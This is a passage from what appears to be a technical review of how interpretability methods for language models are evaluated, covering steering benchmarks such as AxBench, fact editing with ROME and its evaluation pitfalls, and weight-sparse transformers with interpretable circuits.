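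Wrong labels were another problem. A latent labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans, including coffee beans, and steering with it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. Intervention should expose this kind of error.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison that tested methods on both detecting concepts and steering with them. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the written labels of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini helped write 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept.

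In the detection task, a method has to separate new texts that express the concept from texts that don't. Some of the latter are deliberately hard, because they use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers intervene, and a language-model judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: how well the answer incorporates the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

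$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33. Frequent mentions of the concept therefore can't make up for gibberish. Each concept had ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score.

The simplest way to build a steering direction from labelled texts is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

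$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. The fine-tuning baselines trained Gemma on the texts that expressed the concept. One adjusted all of Gemma's weights, one trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), and one learned a small change to its activations (LoReFT). ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

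| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

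Prompting is clearly the better way to make Gemma write about a topic. This is weaker evidence against SAEs as a tool for understanding, because Gemma was trained to follow instructions, and a latent's label can be correct even if a prompt steers the model better. The difference in means is a more relevant comparison because it also gives a direction in the activations, and it outperformed the SAEs on both tasks with only 144 texts per concept.

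The detection scores need a baseline too. A classifier using only the word counts of each text, with no access to Gemma's internals, reached 0.914, so a detection score of 0.917 is little evidence that a latent captures anything beyond vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels, which came from an automated pipeline biased towards single words rather than abstract concepts. The SAEs for the 2B model were also trained on the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, because no others were available.

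Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, along with the topic tags users had given them. For each latent, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which it fired and looked for a tag that matched the posts where this share was high. They then dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's performance on the benchmark but fell short of prompting.

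This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well and that bad labels had hidden them. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had an easier task, because they searched for the concepts that their latents matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then needed a latent for each. Someone who needs to control a particular behaviour can't switch to another one that has a better latent. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a change from the original benchmark, but Wu and colleagues report doing that too.

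### Whether clearer dictionaries steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering, as they should be if a clear label is good evidence of control. It compares 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an automated interpretability score and a steering score from Wu and colleagues' procedure, using 100 of its own latents as the concepts.

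The study compares the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, it checks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The clearer SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

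Some of this weak association may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, $\tau$ averaged only 0.17, and the interval included zero. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, and slightly negative for those with 520 or 820, though each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs. Labels could also contribute to the association, because the judge in the steering test looks for the concept named in the label. An inaccurate label can therefore lower both scores even if the latent is clear.

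The researchers then looked for latents that steer well. An existing method, the output score, finds the tokens that a latent seems to promote and measures how much more likely they become when the latent is amplified. The new method ignores what the tokens are and measures only how much the model's confidence changes. In the version that worked best, confidence depends on the probability of the most likely next token:

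$$C = -\ln p_{\text{top}}$$

If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, $C$ falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The researchers favoured latents that caused large changes in either direction.

| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

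Choosing the right latents roughly doubled the steering score. In the paper's table, scores are about 30% higher on average with its method than with the output score. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement, but that number is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection, such as 146% and 75%. The researchers also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could inflate the gain.

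After selection, $\tau$ fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so an SAE's average interpretability didn't predict how well its best latents would steer. The paper concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. The test doesn't quite show this, because the interpretability score still described the whole SAE. Testing whether the more interpretable of the selected latents steer better would require a score for each latent.

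### Detecting a concept and controlling it

In Wu and colleagues' results, better detection did not always mean better steering. Using labelled texts to choose an SAE latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering. Bhalla and colleagues' probes also steered poorly, even though they identified their topics with 100% accuracy on held-out sentences.

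For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $x = (s+n,\; n)$, where $s$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is an unrelated property. The ideal detector is $w = (1,-1)$, because the first entry minus the second is exactly $s$. But adding $w$ to the activation raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so the best direction for detecting the concept also changes $n$ when used for steering. The direction that changes only $s$ is $(1,0)$, and the difference in means finds it as long as $n$ is unrelated to the concept. This could explain why the difference in means steered better than the probe even though they detected concepts equally well. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for treating an SAE's output directions, rather than its encoder's, as the features.

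Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the same split across 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. They built a single direction for each concept from pairs such as "he" and "she" in the same context. Some directions came from the model's activations and others from gradients, which show how a small change to the activations or weights would affect the probability of each word.

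The intervention score was how far the probability of the target word moved, averaged over strengthening and weakening the concept. To rule out interventions that broke the model, the test allowed only strengths that kept its general language-modelling score at 99% or more of the original. Activation-based directions were best for detecting concepts, but most gradient-based directions were better for controlling them. The SAE latents had the lowest average effect, moving the probability by about 5 percentage points.

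Timing is part of the explanation. If two texts are identical up to "he" or "she", the model's activations are identical until it reads that word. A direction built from the difference in activations therefore represents having just read "she", but steering has to make the model produce "she" next. Choosing SAE latents from activations before the word raised their average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, which is still far below the effect of the gradient methods.

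Gradient directions have an advantage in the test because they are computed from the quantity it measures, the probability of the next word. When Drechsel and Herbold intervened at all layers instead of picking the best one, gradients of the activations lost most of their lead over ordinary activation differences, although gradients of the weights stayed ahead. They measured the effect only at the target word, so the results may not carry over to longer text. Because one direction may not work for both monitoring and controlling a concept, it is sensible to test a separate direction for each.

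### Getting the right words by another route

Even successful steering can mislead. Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which their methods changed the activations and found that, for the same topic, the SAE edits were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when both succeeded. The methods therefore can't all have produced the word by using the same internal representation of the concept.

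One route needs no concept at all. A model scores each possible next word by comparing its final activation with a direction $u$ for that word. If later layers passed an edit through unchanged, adding $\alpha u$ would raise the word's score by

$$\alpha\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

before the final rescaling, whether or not the model had been representing anything related to it. A strong push along a latent's direction can work partly in this way if the direction overlaps with $u$. Successful steering shows that the direction is enough to produce the word, but not that the model normally uses it for that purpose. Ablating the latent on texts where the model does express the concept gives evidence about normal use, though other components may compensate.

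A success rate based on words can also count outputs that merely mention the concept. One SAE intervention produced "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree", which contains the right word but hardly answers the prompt. Wu and colleagues also score relevance and fluency, which guards against the worst cases. Their judge could still give a high concept score to an answer that discusses the concept without showing it. For example, one of their concepts is code with syntax errors, and the judge could give a high score to an essay about syntax errors.

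*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing a single success rate with six measurements: whether an intervention can reach its target, whether reversing it reverses the effect, how the effect changes with the intervention's strength, whether feedback can guide that strength towards a chosen level of behaviour, whether other behaviour stays intact, and whether the intervention works on new inputs. To test feedback, the researcher sets a numerical target and counts how many trials end within a fixed distance of it. This would distinguish a usable control from one that does nothing until it suddenly takes over the text.

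A latent that only changes the model's score for the word "yoga" could still pass tests of whether its effect can be reversed and adjusted. To detect this, researchers need to look for effects beyond the word itself. If the latent represents the concept of yoga, steering with it should also make the model mention poses, mats and breathing, even when the researchers prevent it from writing "yoga".

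## Editing facts in a model

A model is editable to the extent that people can make a chosen, lasting change to it that also updates whatever the change implies and leaves everything else as it was. Researchers usually edit the weights so that the change lasts, whereas steering changes a model's behaviour only while someone intervenes in its activations.

### One edit and six tests

Suppose researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They can then check six things:

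| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | The model answers Rome |
| Generalisation | "Where would I go to see the Eiffel Tower?" | The model answers Rome |
| Locality | "Which city is the Louvre in?" | The model still answers Paris |
| Consequences | "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" | The model answers Italy |
| Fluency | "Describe the Eiffel Tower" | The text is readable and doesn't repeat itself |
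| General ability | An unrelated reasoning test | The score stays the same |

Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity". RAVEL's cause and isolation scores ask similar questions about temporary changes.

An edit should change the facts that follow from it (its consequences) and leave other facts alone (locality). If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also change the tower's country, but not its height. A fair test leaves out questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the 1889 World's Fair, for which Eiffel's company built the tower, now took place in Rome too.

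### ROME and CounterFact

The usual tests come largely from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
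3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

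Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix $W$ in such an MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's average input at the end of "Eiffel Tower", taken over texts with random openings. The value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model predict "Rome". ROME finds it by gradient search, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". It then changes the matrix to

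$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in the same direction by a fraction

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

of the full change. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_*=(1,0)$ and another landmark's key is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, that landmark gets 60% of the shift towards Rome. Locality tests therefore need subjects that resemble the edited one.

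ROME's efficacy was 99.8% on zsRE, an existing set of factual questions, but fine-tuning one layer reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder dataset, CounterFact, from false statements that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. Each record pairs a fact with a false replacement, paraphrases, and neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. For the fact that Paris is in France, a neighbour might be Marseille. Meng and colleagues report that ROME did well on both generalisation and specificity on CounterFact, while other methods sacrificed one or the other.

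### Editing a fact where it doesn't seem to be

Meng and colleagues argued that inserting a fact with both properties "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". If they were right, being able to edit a model would be good evidence of understanding it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a prediction of this argument, that editing a fact should work best where causal tracing finds it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

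$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

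Tracing had little variance to explain, since the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly ROME did at that last layer. Still, ROME could override a fact at layers where tracing found little sign of it, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the layer that was edited.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editors, models and measures. They also tried a variant of the editing task designed to match causal tracing, in which the editor has to restore the true answer when noise is added to the subject. Tracing results then predicted editing success somewhat, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

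So an edit can work without anyone understanding how the model stores the fact. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can affect the answer, but so can the weights in a layer that only passes the answer along. But Hase and colleagues' result concerns one way of locating facts, and a more detailed account of the mechanism might still help researchers choose edits.

### Letting the model finish its own answer

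In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether near-perfect efficacy scores hold up in ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had got wrong. They applied each edit to an unedited copy of the model.

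Average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9% under realistic conditions. Efficacy also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions in QAEdit were not the main cause of the drop.

One cause of inflated scores was teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer before it predicts each new one. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model's first word is "Albert". Without teacher forcing, the model will probably continue with "Einstein". With teacher forcing, it receives "Wilhelm" instead, which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to guess, so it scores two out of three for an answer it would not have given.

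Averaging over tokens inflates the score even without such a mistake. If a model gets each of three tokens right 90% of the time, independently, its average token accuracy is 90%, but the whole answer is right only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time.

Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged so that each row below adds one change to the row above (figures are percentages):

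| Condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A judge marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

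MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers at once. WISE and GRACE store edits in an added memory. GRACE lost most of its score when instructions came before the question, which suggests that it tied the edit to the exact prompt.

For the other four, scores dropped most when the model could generate until it stopped on its own. The usual test cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model writes after that isn't scored. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by about 8 points when there were instructions before the question, and by less than 2 when there were none. Cutting the output short inflated these scores more than teacher forcing did, although the lesson usually drawn from the study is about teacher forcing.

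In some of the remaining failures, the edited model gave the right name but then repeated it over and over or added something false. A user would reject either answer, but the repetition is a failure of fluency. An unedited model can also keep writing after its answer, so the edit may not have caused all of the drop.

### What comes before the question

People usually ask about a fact after other text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts a sentence before each CounterFact prompt. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention basketball or something associated with it, such as FIBA. An edit counts as successful only if the next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one.

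The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B, unedited and after 1,000 edits with MEMIT:

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| Mentions the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% |
| Mentions something related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% |
| Mentions the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% |
| Mentions the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% |

A single sentence containing the old answer halved the success rate, partly because the test is strict. A model that has just read about basketball may mention it again while also giving soccer as Jordan's sport, and the test counts that as a failure. The last row should be compared with a baseline of 40.1%, the success rate when the new answer was mentioned without any edit.

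To check whether the related words mattered, Park and colleagues replaced the sentences with random ones, this time examining only the next 10 tokens. MEMIT succeeded 92.4% of the time after random sentences and 86.5% after sentences related to the old answer. When the sentences came from the user in a chat, these rates fell to 87.4% and 73.9%. Edits may therefore be least reliable in conversation, where most people would encounter them.

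Another editor, EMMET, seemed far more robust but left the model of little use for anything else. Its edits still succeeded 78.0% of the time after a sentence containing the old answer, but the edited model's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4.

### When the old answer is still there

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B Instruct with three recent editors. They then looked for traces of the old answers by giving the model multiple-choice questions with its original answer and the new one as options. They call it surface compliance when the model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the options.

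| Editor | Correct with teacher forcing | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

After RLEdit's edits, the model wrote the new answer 30.6 percentage points more often than it chose it. If the last two columns cover the same questions, at least 30.6% of the edits were surface compliance. With AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, the model wrote and chose the new answer about equally often. But AlphaEdit did more damage elsewhere, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks fell steadily as the number of edits grew.

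Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit didn't really overwrite the old memory. Their test doesn't fully establish this, because its multiple-choice questions list the old answer as an option. Park and colleagues show that seeing the old answer can be enough to make a model return to it, even after an edit that works well when the old answer isn't shown. Editing could also have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

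Other work does suggest that old answers survive an update. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers updated facts by further training rather than a targeted edit. The model then wrote the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, it could accept both the old and the new one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME's edits to different facts depend on a shared attention mechanism, and argues that the edits don't erase what the model knew. This would fit Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works at almost any layer, since an edit that overrides a fact doesn't have to be where the fact is stored.

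A model can also keep using old knowledge when it answers questions about the consequences of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for facts that should change along with the edited one, and found that prominent editors often failed to change them. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports more recent figures for long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the edited answer 60.4% of the time but correctly answered only 7.9% of questions that required combining facts. The paper's own editor, GLIME, reached 83.0% and 18.4%. Such questions are hard even for unedited models, so editing does not account for every wrong answer, but most of these edits were of little use for further reasoning.

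### Whether other answers really stayed the same

Researchers usually test locality by comparing the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset, but the model may not have given those answers before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions on unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's answers agreed with the references only about 33% of the time, as judged by a language model. On the other questions, comparing answers with the reference can't show whether the edit preserved the model's original answer.

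Teacher forcing hides this mismatch. The model got 37.6% of the reference tokens right on questions where it disagreed with the reference, only slightly below the 40.6% it got right where it agreed.

CounterFact's locality test is too lenient because an edit passes as long as the old answer remains more probable than the new one for a neighbouring subject. Suppose that, when asked where the Louvre is, the model originally gave Paris a probability of 0.90 and Rome 0.01. An edit that changes these to 0.30 and 0.25 still passes.

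Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself before and after the edit. They take the $k$ most likely next tokens after each question and measure how many stay in the list:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k^{\text{before}}\cap S_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}$$

To see which measure detects side effects, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and varied a setting that protects other knowledge:

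| Protection | Passes CounterFact's locality test | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| No edits made | 89.3% | 100% |
| 100 times the usual setting | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Usual setting | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| One hundredth of the usual setting | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the old test shows a loss of 1.6 points, even though the most likely next token changed for almost a quarter of the questions.

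The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On zsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on teacher-forced locality (45.3% against 43.3%) but kept the model's original next token much less often (32.6% against 46.0%). The unedited model scored only 38.6% on teacher-forced locality, below both edited models, even though it preserves all of its own behavior. That score must therefore partly reflect something other than preservation.

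The new measure has the opposite weakness of counting changes in wording even when the knowledge is the same. It uses only the first token after the question, so an edit that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "The Louvre is in Paris" counts as a change. It is better at detecting changes than at showing whether they matter, so researchers could use it to find affected questions and then read the full answers.

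### Many edits in a row

A model in use would constantly need new corrections. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, then tested the model. On Llama 3 8B under realistic conditions, ROME's success rate fell from 69.1% for single edits to 0.1% after the sequence, and MEMIT's fell from 64.9% to zero. Fine-tuning still succeeded 22.9% of the time but preserved almost none of the unrelated answers in the locality test. GRACE preserved all of them, but only 2.2% of its edits worked.

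MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no editor reached 30% with any batch size tested. Newer methods can handle more edits. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit remained stable until about 3,000 edits and then declined sharply. GLIME, which keeps training on earlier edits and on unrelated examples of good answers, remained much more stable up to 5,000.

Editing the same fact repeatedly also makes edits less reliable, even when a later edit repeats an earlier one. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 answers, replaced them with false ones, and then put the first answers back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third.

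An efficacy test will reveal edits that fail outright, but a paper that reports only efficacy and locality can miss severe damage to the model's other abilities. Anand (2026) gives an example in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of five combinations of model and editor did no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though their edit success was still 100% and their locality scores looked clean.

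Anand also found that editing causes damage that a loss of general ability doesn't explain. The test gives the model a passage that contradicts its stored answer about an unedited fact, then measures whether the model favours the passage or the stored answer. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. This matters for systems that look up documents before they answer.

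Long sequences of edits don't always make a model collapse. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through stories and reasoning questions. It reported that earlier edits faded only modestly over five batches, with no loss on MMLU. The method is closer to ordinary training than to changing one matrix, but the results suggest that the collapse comes from particular editing methods rather than from adding facts in general.

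### A better editor or a more editable model

All of these studies compare editors. If GLIME does better than AlphaEdit on the same Llama model, the editor is better and the model is as editable as it was before. To show that a new architecture or training method makes models more editable, a study needs to apply the same editor and the same edits to two models of equal capability.

Jung and colleagues' results show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. They used the same editors and facts on two models of similar size:

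| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B, teacher forcing | Qwen2.5 7B, teacher forcing | Llama 3.1 8B, own words | Qwen2.5 7B, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 98.6% | 60.4% | 20.1% |
| WISE | 47.9% | 51.2% | 19.3% | 27.4% |
| GLIME | 93.7% | 95.8% | 83.0% | 77.2% |

With teacher forcing, Qwen looks more editable than Llama under AlphaEdit, GLIME and WISE. When the models write their own answers, Llama looks more editable under AlphaEdit and GLIME but not under WISE, where Qwen still does better. A claim that a model is more editable should therefore hold for several editors under realistic generation.

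An editor's score also depends on its settings. Gu and colleagues left out the Mistral model because AlphaEdit has no published settings for it and scored zero. That score doesn't show that Mistral is hard to edit. The editor should get the same amount of tuning for each model, using facts that are not in the final test.

Equal capability matters because a weaker model may have less to overwrite. If it never learned where the Eiffel Tower is, editing it to answer "Rome" adds a fact instead of replacing one, so there is no old answer that could return. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only questions that both models answer correctly before the edit, and by checking that both assign about the same probability to the correct answers.

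*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) comes close to this design. It applies ROME to the same 2,000 CounterFact records in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer, and Mamba-2.8b, a model of similar size with a different architecture. Even here, it is not entirely clear what counts as the same editor, because the researchers tried three kinds of weight matrix in each Mamba layer but only one in Pythia. This gave Mamba more chances of a good result. Choosing the matrix and layer using one set of facts and reporting the score on another would remove that advantage.

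Some architectures have their own editing method, such as the token-level swaps in STEM, a variant of the transformer. An ordinary model has no equivalent operation, so researchers can only compare the models using the best editor available for each. A better result would then reflect both the model and its editor. Testing both models with the same standard editor as well would help show how much of the gain comes from the model.

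## Comparing models trained to be interpretable with ordinary ones

To test whether a training method makes models more interpretable, researchers usually train one model with an interpretability constraint and one without it, match them on capability, and measure both the same way. The SoLU study did this with human ratings.

Researchers can match the models on loss or on compute. Matching on compute shows how much the interpretability constraint raises the loss, which matching on loss hides.

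### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

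The researchers then compared circuits, the small sets of connected components that carry out one behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average activation over the training text. A node is one neuron, or one channel through which a layer reads or writes information. At a loss of 0.15, the correct token typically gets a probability of $e^{-0.15}$, or about 86%.

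The score was the average number of edges across the tasks, where an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two of the remaining nodes. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

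Pruning tests whether a circuit is sufficient, since the circuit has to do the task while everything else is frozen. To test whether the circuits were also necessary, the researchers froze only each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. Performance collapsed, so the rest of the model could not do the tasks well on its own.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates its type. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

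Gao and colleagues report that sparse models, though easier to interpret, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect it to produce a frontier model.

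One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. The researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with linear maps that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The method worked less well for a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. These experiments cover only two hand-picked channels, but they test control over a model that had no sparsity constraint.

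### Predicting where a model will fail

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out what each one did.

One circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a signal, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. In an invented example, each opening bracket has a signal of 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is only 0.05, and the model treats it as flat.

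The researchers predicted that long lists would fool the model, and these lists fooled it even without pruning. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error.

These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because they could easily have been wrong. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists. Studying the sparse model therefore taught researchers something useful about dense ones, but a failure on long lists doesn't identify this particular mechanism. The sparse model's errors closely tracked the activation of the channel that the circuit uses to represent depth, which is more specific evidence for that mechanism.

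### Whether small circuits follow from sparse weights

A metric restates the training objective if training already pushes the model towards a good score on it. One way to check is to ask whether a model could fully satisfy the training constraint and still score badly on the metric. If it couldn't, a good score mainly confirms that training worked.

Circuit size partly reflects the sparsity constraint itself. Suppose a circuit has 20 neurons, each of which could read from any of 20 channels. In a dense model, these nodes have 400 edges between them. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero and the zeros are placed at random, they have about four. One of the researchers behind the method acknowledges the connection in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, which says that weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if neurons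 and channels count as the features.

The result isn't guaranteed, though, because four edges may not be enough to do the task, and a sparse model could have needed so many extra nodes that its circuits ended up just as large. Counting nodes instead of edges is therefore a fairer test. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) did this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

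The ratio also depends on which units researchers count in the dense model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE latents do. If so, counting neurons is fair to the dense model, but counting single channels between layers may not be, since a dense model can represent a feature as a direction across many channels. A dense circuit might therefore look large partly because one feature is counted as many channels.

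### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit is useful only if the original model relies on it in the same way. Drori found four signs that pruning can produce circuits that don't meet this condition.

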